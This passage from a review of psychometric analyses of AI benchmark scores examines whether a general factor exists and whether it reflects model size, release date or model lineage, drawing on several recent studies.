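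Epoch AI suggests that this component, which could be named "agency", reflects what Anthropic chose to work on. Agentic skill may well be an ability too, but it shows up as a separate dimension here because Anthropic invested in it more than other developers did. The component's exact make-up is uncertain because many scores were missing, and Epoch estimated them from the scores of the five most similar AI models.

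Epoch AI uses the result to distinguish two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent one, since investment in agents did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

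### Studies that find several dimensions

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) report eight factors in the scores of 60 AI models on 44 tasks. They named these factors, which include general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialist question answering, and graduate-level reasoning. Some tasks that look alike load on different factors. For example, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, loads on the reasoning factor, while TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, loads mainly on long-document comprehension.

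The number eight is doubtful. Maimon and colleagues chose it using Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, and a target of explaining 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule doesn't account for eigenvalues that exceed 1 by chance. In a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, the largest eigenvalue is around 3.3 and more than a dozen exceed 1. Parallel analysis, which compares eigenvalues with those from random data, would therefore have set a much higher threshold.

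The factors don't depend on a few AI models or on any one task. Removing a random 30% of the models rotated the factors by less than 14 degrees, and removing any single task rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees. But some of the factors are weak. The largest loading on the social and ethical judgement factor is 0.38, so this factor accounts for only 14% of the variance in the task it describes best.

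Eight factors are also compatible with a strong general one. Maimon and colleagues require their factors to be uncorrelated and favour rotations that make each task load on as few factors as possible, which can hide a general factor. In the earlier example, two arithmetic and two planning tests correlate at 0.64 within each subject and 0.32 between subjects. An analyst can describe these correlations with a general factor that loads at 0.69 on all four tests, plus a weaker factor that loads at +0.40 on arithmetic and −0.40 on planning. Rotation turns these into an arithmetic factor, which loads at 0.77 on the arithmetic tests and 0.21 on the planning tests, and a planning factor with these loadings reversed. The rotated factors fit the correlations equally well but no longer include a general factor.

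The paper's outside evidence does not favour eight factors either. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Across 13 models, Arena ratings correlated at 0.73 with the average of the eight factor scores and at about 0.86 with a plain average of the task scores.

*BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the non-profit AI laboratory Ai2, gives a more convincing case of two dimensions. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional version of item response theory to 100 AI models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six benchmarks tested general reasoning and ten tested safety, for example by asking for help with a crime. The software had no information about which benchmarks were which, yet it recovered a safety dimension and a reasoning dimension each time Ai2 ran the analysis.

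Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, followed reasoning much more closely than safety, although developers usually count it as a safety test. This is probably because its questions require keeping track of who did what. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and counts a refusal or a failure to answer as the desired result, so AI models that reason better tend to score lower on it.

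Safety in this sense is partly a disposition rather than an ability. An AI model that refuses to write a phishing email may still be able to write one. So it isn't surprising that refusing and reasoning vary separately, and this doesn't show that abilities such as planning and mathematics would too.

Even a single safety benchmark may measure several dimensions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HarmBench, which tests whether AI models comply with harmful requests, and rejects a one-factor explanation of the scores because several eigenvalues exceed those of comparable random data. The analysis could not establish what the extra dimensions represent. Copyright may be one, since Ai2 found that HarmBench's questions about reproducing copyrighted text were much less closely aligned with safety than its other questions.

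### Six structures on one leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of structures. They used almost 88 million answers to questions from six benchmarks, given by 4,287 AI models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by Hugging Face. Because fitting all the questions at once was not feasible, they drew a small random set from each benchmark, fitted all six structures to the same questions, and repeated this 400 times.

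Their shuffling of questions among the benchmarks, mentioned earlier, shows how much of each structure's fit depends on the real labels. These are the average CFIs from one of their two estimation methods (the earlier figures were medians, so they differ slightly):

| Structure | CFI with real labels | CFI with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| One general factor | 0.76 | 0.76 (labels play no part) |
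| Higher-order factor | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Correlated factors | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The general factor accounts for most of the model's fit. Adding a specific factor for each benchmark raises the comparative fit index (CFI) from 0.76 to 0.84, but adding specific factors for random groups of questions raises it to 0.80. Almost half of the improvement therefore comes from the flexibility of the bifactor model rather than from how the benchmarks group the questions. Questions in different benchmarks probably share features that the benchmark labels don't capture, such as answer formats.

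Hardy and colleagues prefer the ordinary bifactor model. It fitted significantly better than every simpler structure in all their draws, and it predicted held-out answers best, though by a narrow margin. The version with correlated specific factors fits better still, but it predicts poorly, so they treat it as a check on flexibility.

This case is reasonable but not decisive. None of the structures reaches the conventional CFI threshold of 0.95, and all of them underestimate how strongly questions from different benchmarks are related. The prediction results are also odd, because correlated factors and the higher-order factor fit almost equally well but have median AUCs of 0.55 and 0.89 on held-out answers. With six benchmarks, the correlated version has only nine more quantities to estimate, which seems too few to explain the gap in a sample this large. Unstable estimates of the AI models'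 factor levels may explain part of it.

Some of the specific factors are also hard to measure. Reliability is the share of the variation in an estimate that is repeatable rather than noise. In the bifactor model, it was 0.85 for the general factor, 0.68 for the factor specific to IFEval (a test of following explicit instructions), and 0.62 for the one specific to a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. For the factors specific to the other four benchmarks, it was between 0.25 and 0.29. Once the general factor is accounted for, scores on those four benchmarks do little to distinguish one AI model from another.

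### What moves with size, and what moves with tuning

Hardy and colleagues then estimated how each factor changes with an AI model's size and training, allowing for differences between the people who submitted the models. The effects are measured in approximate standard deviations of the factor. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which here measure how stable each effect is across different samples of questions.

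| Factor | What the benchmark tests | Ten times more parameters | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | All six benchmarks | +1.05 (0.97) | −0.22 (0.86) |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and problem solving across subjects | +0.52 (0.57) | +0.08 (0.19) |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard high-school mathematics | +0.13 (0.18) | +0.29 (0.86) |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | +0.07 (0.20) | −0.66 (0.44) |
| MuSR | Informal reasoning from scattered information | +0.04 (0.07) | −1.03 (0.47) |
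| BBH | A mixture of difficult reasoning tasks | −0.05 (0.05) | −0.03 (0.05) |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | −0.08 (0.39) | +1.82 (0.99) |

Larger AI models score higher mainly on the general factor. Of the specific factors, only the one for MMLU-Pro rises substantially with size, which makes sense if larger models store more facts. The relationship was weaker in Ilić and Gignac's older sample, where the specific factor for knowledge and reading correlated at only 0.11 with the number of parameters.

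A larger AI model will usually score higher on GPQA and BBH because general ability rises by a full unit with every tenfold increase in size. The separate GPQA and BBH factors hardly change with size, but they contain only what is left after general ability is accounted for. Hardy and colleagues use these factors to suggest that knowledge scales while complex reasoning stagnates, which is misleading because it leaves out the gains from general ability.

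The last column covers instruction tuning, further training that teaches an AI model to do what users ask. A chat template is the markup that presents text to a model as a conversation, and Hardy and colleagues use its presence as a sign of this training. Having a template is associated with a gain of 1.82 on the IFEval factor and a loss of 1.03 on the MuSR factor. Hardy and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may impair flexible reasoning.

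The gain on IFEval is much more certain than the loss on MuSR. Based on the reliabilities, the standard deviation of the effect across draws is about 0.2 for IFEval and about 1.1 for MuSR, which is as large as the MuSR effect itself.

The analysis has a separate entry for chat models, which developers have tuned for conversation, and its effects have the opposite signs (−0.84 for IFEval and +0.52 for MuSR). Adding up the relevant effects puts a chat model with a template 1.84 higher on the IFEval factor, 1.21 lower on the MuSR factor, and almost level on the general factor (0.08 lower), compared with an AI model that has only been through pretraining and has no template. The trade-off therefore remains. But nobody assigned AI models to tuning at random, and a template changes how the test questions reach the model, so some of the difference may come from the test conditions rather than the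 training.

### How many axes do six benchmarks provide?

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, propose a measure that doesn't require choosing a structure or a number of factors. They call it effective dimensionality (ED). The analyst computes the principal components, takes the share of the variance that each accounts for, and calculates

ED = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where p₁ is the share of the first component, p₂ that of the second, and so on. If one component accounts for everything, ED is 1. If six components account for a sixth each, it is 6.

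On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the first component accounts for 76% of the variance in the six benchmark scores. Dividing 1 by the sum of the components' squared shares of variance gives the number of equally strong, unrelated scores that would provide the same variety. For shares of 0.76, 0.15, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01, with a sixth too small to matter, this is 1/0.604, or about 1.7. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, have a correlation of 0.96 and are close to interchangeable, so averaging all six scores effectively counts the same thing twice.

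ED squares the shares, so it depends mostly on the largest one. With a first share of 76%, ED is about 1.6 if the remaining 24% belongs to one further axis and about 1.7 if it is spread evenly over five. An ED below 2 therefore doesn't show that there are fewer than two abilities. Sha and Zhao describe ED as a way of screening for redundancy rather than a literal count of factors.

### Why the counts differ

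Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. An ability that only one test measures cannot appear as a factor, because it ends up in that test's leftover variance. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor in ten benchmarks, which means that no group of those benchmarks shared enough beyond the general factor to stand out from noise. The models could still have other abilities. Ai2 included ten safety benchmarks and found a safety dimension, which it would probably have missed with only one.

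A benchmark's labels are a poor guide to how varied its tests are. Sha and Zhao found that a benchmark of function calling (using other software through written commands) has 20 categories but an ED of 1.5. BigCodeBench, labeled only as practical coding, has an ED of 29, although only eight or nine of its dimensions exceed what chance would produce.

Whether the analyst uses total scores or single answers can matter even more. Imagine two benchmarks with 100 questions each, measuring two abilities that correlate at 0.83. Suppose that any two questions correlate at 0.12 if they are in the same benchmark and at 0.10 if they are in different ones, since a single answer is mostly noise. The results depend heavily on the level of analysis:

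| | 200 single questions | Two benchmark averages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first component | 11% | 89% |
| Effective dimensionality | 58 | 1.2 |

Neither column shows that there are two abilities. Averaging removes the noise in single answers, which makes the benchmarks look nearly identical, while the question-level analysis counts the noise as extra dimensions. Real data show the same effect. Sha and Zhao find an ED of 1.1 for MMLU-Pro when they use scores on its 14 subjects and 6.8 when they use single questions, though the two analyses use different samples of AI models. The 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues report therefore can't be compared with a percentage from question-level data.

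Averaging can also make data look more complex. On the function-calling benchmark, the second component accounts for 26% of the variance in category scores but only 5% in question scores. One likely reason is that each category contributes a single score, so a small, unusual category counts as much as a large one. Sha and Zhao estimate that right-or-wrong scoring also inflates ED, roughly doubling it, and that correlations designed for such data would lower MMLU-Pro's ED from 6.8 to about 4.

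The result also depends on which AI models are sampled and whether the analyst holds model size constant, as Kearns does. Across seven subsets of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the ED of the same six benchmarks ranged from 1.49 to 2.20, and in one curated subset, scores on MATH and MuSR correlated negatively.

### What a large first factor leaves out

A general factor that accounts for two thirds or three quarters of the variance still leaves large differences between AI models. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, scores on a typical test had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, so among AI models with the same general ability, the standard deviation would still be about 12 points. Very little of that is random error, since the tests' median reliability of 0.97 implies an error of about 3.5 points. Someone choosing an AI model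 for a particular job would want to know about a 12-point difference, even if it hardly affects the overall ranking.

Differences outside general ability matter most among the best AI models, whose general ability is similar. Sha and Zhao gave the six benchmarks random weights and found that the top AI model changed 38% of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st out of 4,576 in mathematics. When Hardy and colleagues ranked AI models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average, about 90% of those in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1% kept its place in that group. They attribute such changes largely to noise in the leaderboard. Some of the changes may instead reflect real strengths that the general factor excludes, such as following instructions.

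Developers can change a factor a lot even if it explains little of the variance in scores. Instruction following accounts for a small part of the variation on the leaderboard, and larger AI models are no better at it once general ability is taken out. Yet tuned and untuned models differ on this factor by nearly two standard deviations, which is larger than the gain in the general factor from a tenfold increase in model size.

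## Is the general factor an ability, or a trace of size, date and shared ancestry?

Anything that raises many scores at once will produce a general factor, whether or not it is an ability. Suppose two benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with the logarithm of model size and have no other connection. They will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other, but not at all among models of the same size. With ten such benchmarks, one factor with loadings of 0.8 fits the correlations perfectly, and the first principal component accounts for 68% of the variance. Researchers have reported similar figures for real benchmarks, but in this example the factor is just model size.

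A general factor that rises with model size could still be an ability. Larger AI models may do better at trivia because they store more facts, and better at algebra because they can carry out more steps, with size as the only link between the two scores. Or size may raise a single ability that both trivia and algebra need. If size completely determines that ability, the two scores will be uncorrelated among models of the same size under either explanation, so we can't use them to tell which is right. If size only partly determines the ability, some correlation will remain. For example, if the ability correlates at 0.8 with log size and both benchmarks load at 0.9 on the ability, their scores will correlate at 0.81 across the whole sample and at 0.61 among models of the same size.

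### Taking size out of the scores

Kearns suspected that earlier researchers had mistaken model size for an ability. The broadest factor that Burnell, Hao and colleagues found correlated at 0.70 with log size. To test this, Kearns took the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which include detecting sarcasm, parsing logical formulas and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when Kearns predicted each subtask's score from log size, using an S-shaped curve, and correlated the prediction errors instead of the scores.

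Model size accounts for some of the general factor, but much of the factor remains after adjusting for size. Size predicted between 12% and 52% of the variance in each subtask, so if size were the only reason subtasks correlated, no pair could correlate much above 0.52. The average pair exceeded that. Adjusting for size reduced the largest eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34, and the first component's share of the variance from 62% to 49%.

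Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the general factor is "illusory" and mainly a proxy for size. Kearns bases this on a comparison of five-factor analyses. The percentages below are shares of the variance that the five factors explain together.

| Scores | Is size in the equations? | Largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72% and 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37% and 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36% and 14% |

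Kearns compares the first row with the last, where the dominant factor has split. Between those rows, Kearns both transforms the scores and adds size. The factor has already split in the middle row, where only the scores are transformed, and adding size changes almost nothing. The transformation stretches the scale near the top and near the guessing rate. On a test where guessing never works, moving from 90% to 95% counts for as much as moving from 50% to 68%. So the 72% factor disappears because of the transformation, and the comparison is not evidence that the factor was size.

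A general factor may also underlie the split factors. Kearns allows them to correlate, and size predicts 38%, 55% and 42% of their variance. If size were their only connection, they would correlate at roughly 0.4 to 0.5. A higher-order general factor could account for such correlations. The shares also depend on how the analyst rotates the factors, as in the earlier example with arithmetic and planning, whereas the eigenvalues do not.

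Kearns interprets the three factors as abilities that emerge one after another as AI models grow. The first covers simple counting and parsing. The second covers logical steps and judgements such as spotting sarcasm. The third covers long chains of state-tracking, which mainly the largest models can do. This is plausible, but the tasks also get harder from the first factor to the third, so the factors may partly separate levels of difficulty rather than kinds of ability.

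Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one subtask at a time, estimating each AI model's abilities from the other 18, and using them to predict the highest fifth of the scores on the missing one. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for a rival method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The gain over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask, which involved working out when events happened. Even a significant gain would not have isolated the effect of size, because the rival method omits both size and the factor equation's allowance for noise. The comparison with size alone is more informative, because it shows that an AI model's other scores contain a good deal of useful information that its parameter count does not.

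Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale. Developers can train two AI models of equal size on very different amounts of text, and some of the remaining correlation may come from that difference.

### A correlation that changes sign

Whether two benchmarks share a general factor can depend on which AI models are in the sample. Sha and Zhao found that scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH and the informal-reasoning benchmark MuSR correlate at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but at −0.64 in a subset of 188 models.

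Holding model size constant does not remove the reversal, although Sha and Zhao attribute it to size in their introduction. The correlation falls to +0.32 in the full leaderboard (for the 3,502 models of known size) and hardly changes in the subset, where it becomes −0.625. They later acknowledge that something other than size must affect the subset, perhaps selection or differences in training.

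Selection can create a negative correlation. If AI models score 1, 2 or 3 on each of two tests, and all nine combinations are equally common, the tests are uncorrelated. Among models with a total of at least 5, only three combinations remain (2 and 3, 3 and 2, 3 and 3), and the correlation is −0.5, because a model that scores 2 on one test needs a 3 on the other to be included. The 188 models were those with published scores for every subtask. They over-represent well-known models, which may well have attracted attention because of their high totals. Training could contribute too, since the chat-template effects that Hardy and colleagues estimated for MATH and MuSR also had opposite signs, though the MuSR estimate was very uncertain.

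Which correlation matters depends on which models are being compared. Someone deciding whether to replace a small AI model with a much larger one can expect both scores to rise. But among the subset's models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, the two scores correlate at −0.68, so a total score will be a poor guide to choosing between them. Sha and Zhao prove that when two benchmarks correlate at ρ, no positively weighted total can correlate above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. This ceiling is 0.87 when ρ is +0.5 and 0.42 when it is −0.64.

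Psychologists can try to sample from a human population that exists independently of their study. Kearns doubts that AI models form a population in this sense. Developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the mix of models changes much faster than human abilities do.

### Years of releases in one table

Pooling old and new AI models inflates correlations, much as pooling small and large ones does. Suppose that among models released in any one year, two benchmarks correlate at 0.3 and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. If average scores on both rise by 15 points a year, the correlation across five years of releases will be 0.87, even though it is still 0.3 within each year. In real data, *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) finds that size and release date are the strongest correlates of benchmark performance.

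In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) measured the effect of release date on the benchmark scores of recent AI models, most of which have no published parameter count. Zhu used a July 2026 leaderboard with 12 benchmarks, four of them meant to represent paid work or tool use. Complete scores were available for 96 configurations, each an AI model at one reasoning-effort setting. Release date predicted about half the variance in the first factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

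That drop of 14.9 points is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +32.7. With only one row for each distinct AI model, the share starts higher, at 90.2%, and drops by 24.1 points. Among 58 configurations with known training compute, removing date alone lowers the share by 16.5 points, but removing both date and compute lowers it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests that date and compute overlap, since later models tend to be larger. Overlap could explain why compute adds nothing, but not why the drop gets smaller, so the share is probably unstable in a sample of this size.

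Parallel analysis kept exactly one factor before and after adjusting for date, so date does not explain the whole general factor. The four work benchmarks did not form their own factor, but three factors predicted scores on a left-out work benchmark slightly better than a plain average of the other benchmarks did (81% of the variance against 77%). The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods but worse with tree-based methods, which fitted less well.

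Newer AI models have better data and training methods. If these improved a general ability, adjusting for date would remove that improvement along with everything else that changed. The adjusted scores would still show whether models that beat their contemporaries on one benchmark tend to beat them on others.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asks whether the general factor has changed over time, using scores for 39 AI models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of the models had complete scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, and among these the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Removing a straight-line trend in release date reduced this share to 77% and the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. As in Zhu's data, one factor survived parallel analysis.

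Krakauer then divided the AI models into four periods and repeated the analysis on four of the benchmarks:

| Period | AI models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the results to mean that the general factor peaked while every company was training larger models on more data, and declined as companies began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering. The samples are far too small to establish this explanation. A correlation of 0.90 among eight models is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.53 to 0.98, and one of 0.73 among seven models with anything from −0.05 to 0.96. With only four models, the first component would explain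 more than half the variance on average even if the four benchmarks were unrelated. Krakauer says the results for the last period are only descriptive, and parallel analysis does not support a second factor in any period where the analysis can be run.

A real decline could also come from AI models approaching full marks on an old benchmark. The differences between their scores then shrink and noise makes up more of the remaining differences, which lowers correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

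Krakauer also reports that after removing the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative, with an average of −0.24, and interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. The negative average is mostly a result of arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is close to subtracting each AI model's own average, and the remainders must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. It is more interesting that competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate positively (0.59), as do grade-school arithmetic and coding (0.53). These two pairs also have the highest correlations when Krakauer removes the date trend instead of the first component, though again with only 19 models.

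### Relatives on the leaderboard

Most entries on a public leaderboard are built from other models. A developer can download a base model and train it further (fine-tuning), or average the parameters of several fine-tuned models (merging). *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) identified the base model for 3,360 of the 4,576 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard. It counted 796 entries from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, including 332 from Qwen2.5-14B alone. *Understanding LLM Development Through Longitudinal Study* (2024) found that, on a Korean leaderboard, models with only pretraining fell from 37% of submissions at the start to none by August 2024.

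Some of these related models hardly differ. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a merging method that produces models close to the base model in both parameters and scores. Uploading ten of these merged models adds ten rows to the table but very little new information.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If n cases come in families of m, and members of a family correlate at ρ, then for estimating an average the sample is worth only

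n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. For 4,000 AI models in families of 200 with ρ = 0.5, that is about 40. The rule for correlations is more complicated, but the loss is of the same kind. An analyst who treats the rows as independent will get intervals that are far too narrow and will find factors that merely distinguish one family from another.

Including related models can make the general factor look larger or smaller, depending on how they differ. Models that differ mainly in overall quality add to it, while versions of one model tuned for different purposes can weaken it. In Zhu's data, keeping one row per AI model raised the first factor's share of the variance.

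The structure of the scores also varies between model families. Jin and colleagues ran a separate principal component analysis on the descendants of each of eight popular base models. For five of these, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the three main components span almost the same space. The components for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B are clearly different. Using only the descendants of Qwen2.5-14B to fill in their missing scores worked better than using the whole leaderboard. A factor from the full leaderboard therefore blends the structures of different families, and the mix depends partly on which base models were popular with hobbyists.

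One remedy is to compare AI models within one family, which holds the architecture, pretraining data and usually the size constant. This requires knowing which models are related, and developers don't always say. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that two AI models from different companies, Google and Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A method called PhyloLM can help in such cases. It treats a prompt as a gene and the first four characters of the response as a variant of that gene, then calculates a genetic distance between AI models (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026).

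But shared ancestry only partly explains why AI models resemble each other. Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to this rate, and sharing an architecture added about 8. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers even after the analysis controlled for developer and architecture. They may be converging because they learn from similar data, which could also make their strengths rise together.

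### Four explanations from psychology

Psychologists face the same question about people. Krakauer distinguishes between g as the statistical correlation among test scores and g as a single capacity that causes it. Charles Spearman believed in both, but three later theories explain the correlation without a single capacity.

If Spearman's theory holds for AI models, performance on every test depends partly on a shared capacity, and improving that capacity should raise each test's score in proportion to its loading on the general factor. The effect of model size comes close to this pattern, since size affects scores mainly through the general factor. But the same pattern also fits a theory with no general capacity.

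The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that theory in 1916. He supposed that the mind contains a very large number of small independent elements, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. If one test uses a share p of the elements and another uses a share q, they will have some elements in common and correlate, on average, at √(pq). This equals √p × √q, so it has the same form as a product of loadings. Four tests that use 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of the elements will produce the same correlations as the earlier four-test example with one ability, and will pass Spearman's test for a general factor.

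For an AI model, the elements might be facts, word patterns or small procedures. A larger model would have a little more of everything, which again raises each test score in proportion to the test's loading. The theories differ on what happens when part of a model is removed. On Thomson's account, removing a few elements should harm only the tests that use them, and no single component exists whose removal would harm every test in proportion to its loading. His theory also predicts that tests with more elements in common will correlate more strongly. In Sha and Zhao's data from BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, two tasks that used the same software libraries were hardly more likely to be solved by the same AI models (library overlap and similarity of results correlated at 0.06). This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which the elements are the visible topics of a task.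 Other elements, such as ways of structuring a program, could still overlap, but nobody has counted those.

Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, attributes the correlations to growth. Abilities start out unrelated, but each helps the others to develop, as when reading helps a child to acquire knowledge and knowledge makes reading easier. In the simplest case, with two abilities, development ends where

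x₁ = k₁ + m·x₂ and x₂ = k₂ + m·x₁

Here k₁ and k₂ are the levels each ability would reach alone, and m is how strongly each ability helps the other. If k₁ and k₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the resulting abilities correlate at 2m/(1 + m²). When m is 0.5, the correlation is 0.8, even though the abilities have no common cause.

If mutualism holds for AI models, the correlations should be weak early in training and grow as it proceeds, and extra training in one ability should speed up the learning of others. Testing the first prediction would require scores from many independently trained models at several points during their training. Krakauer's comparison across periods doesn't provide these scores, because it uses different finished models.

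Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway set out in 2016, is closer to Thomson's view, but it holds that some processes matter much more than others. Almost every kind of test depends on a few general processes, such as holding information in mind and controlling attention, while other processes are used in only one kind. The general processes act as bottlenecks, so a person with poor attention will fail both verbal and spatial questions, however good their vocabulary. On this theory, the general factor summarises these processes and does not cause anything itself. An AI model's bottlenecks might include following complicated instructions or keeping track of a long text.

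The theory implies that scores should correlate most strongly among weak AI models, which get stuck at the bottlenecks, and less among strong ones. Sha and Zhao ranked the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by total score and calculated effective dimensionality, which is lower when scores correlate more strongly, in groups of 500. It was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle, and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The rise at the top fits the theory, but the theory predicts a low value at the bottom. This isn't a fair test, though, because the weakest models often score close to the guessing rate, where noise hides any correlation, and because sorting models by total score removes a different amount of general variation from each group.

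None of these results singles out one explanation. Mutualism and process overlap make the more useful predictions for AI, because these are easier to test in a model than in a child. Researchers can save copies of the model throughout training or interfere with one process at a time.

### Differences between AI models and the organisation inside one

All the factors so far describe how AI models differ from one another, not how any one of them works. In the earlier example, translation and arithmetic scores correlated strongly across models, although training could change either one alone. Conversely, all models might use the same internal machinery for both tasks and differ only in how much vocabulary and how many multiplication facts their developers had supplied. The scores could then be uncorrelated even though damage to the machinery would ruin both.

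Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for structure at both levels. If several questions depend on the same missing knowledge, an AI model should tend to get them right or wrong together. Ali had a model answer a benchmark repeatedly and checked whether its results on different questions were correlated across runs. There were no detectable correlations when the answers were drawn independently. Correlations appeared only when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt.

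When an AI model answers the same set of questions repeatedly, its parameters, and so its knowledge, stay the same. If it draws each answer separately, only chance varies between repetitions, and chance on one question is independent of chance on another. Two questions could therefore depend on exactly the same fact and still show no correlation across repetitions, so the lack of correlation does not show that the model's knowledge has no structure.

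Ali found structure beyond overall skill across 24 AI models, but the largest part of it was a tendency to choose certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ali also counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right option in every rotation. This left a marginal excess of structure, which Ali traced to Llama-3.2-1B again and to two pairs of near-duplicate models. A second factor in a sample like this could easily have been mistaken for an ability.

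To find out how abilities are organised inside an AI model, researchers therefore need to vary the model itself. They can train it further on one kind of task, or disable some of its components, and then measure which other scores change.

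## Do planning, causal reasoning and metacognition behave as separate abilities?

Many lists of AI abilities include planning, causal reasoning and metacognition, usually as separate entries. A separate entry is useful if different tests of the ability agree and provide information that an AI model's general level does not. If two planning tests correlate no better with each other than with a trivia quiz, there is little reason to speak of a planning ability.

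### One planning ability or two?

Huang and colleagues compared adding abilities with multiplying them, as described earlier, to find out whether planning is a single ability. They used ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark of formal puzzles such as delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. Each puzzle specifies a starting situation, a goal, and the conditions and effects of every action. The benchmark has eight subtasks of 130 questions each, 1,040 in all. The last two columns show how difficult each subtask is on the two abilities the analysis found, where 0 is average.

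| What the AI model must do | Difficulty on the first ability | Difficulty on the second ability |
|---|---|---|
| List every action that is possible now | +1.74 | +1.06 |
| Find the first step of a plan that cannot be carried out | +1.51 | −1.64 |
| Choose a next action that leads towards the goal | +0.64 | −0.18 |
| State what an action changes | +0.31 | −0.85 |
| Name a fact that must become true in every successful plan | −0.71 | +0.64 |
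| Remove unnecessary steps from a plan | −0.81 | −3.17 |
| Name an action that can never become possible | −1.11 | +3.63 |
| Name a fact that can never become true | −1.57 | +0.50 |

Huang and colleagues tested publicly downloadable Qwen, Gemma and Granite models with up to 27 billion parameters. The models worked in three conditions: answering straight away, reasoning step by step first, or using an agent program to keep notes in files about the situations they had explored. The researchers treated each combination of model and condition as a separate test-taker.

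They then fitted statistical models with one to four abilities. The held-out error below is the average of −ln p over answers not used in the fitting, where p is the probability that the statistical model gave to the actual result. Lower is better in every column.

| Statistical model | Held-out error | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.3571 | 21,245 | 21,460 |
| Two abilities that add | 0.3528 | 23,033 | 23,462 |
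| Two abilities that multiply | 0.3249 | 20,978 | 21,408 |
| Three abilities that multiply | 0.3208 | 22,824 | 23,468 |
| Four abilities that multiply | 0.3194 | 24,773 | 25,632 |

Huang and colleagues chose a statistical model in which two abilities multiply, which had the lowest AIC and BIC. The first ability, which they call operational reasoning, is working out what a particular action requires and does. The second, structural enumeration, is working out what can or must happen across all possible sequences of actions. Operational reasoning rises steeply with the logarithm of AI model size (a coefficient of +4.34) and with step-by-step reasoning (+1.81). Structural enumeration hardly changes with size (+0.07) and falls slightly with step-by-step reasoning (−0.39).

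The BIC result depends on what counts as a case. BIC minus AIC equals d(ln n − 2), where d is the number of estimated quantities and n is the sample size. For the one-ability version, the difference is 214.8 and d is 1,089, so n must have been 9. Huang and colleagues do not say how they set n, but they probably counted the nine AI models. Their appendix gives 27 test-takers for this analysis because each model was tested in three conditions.

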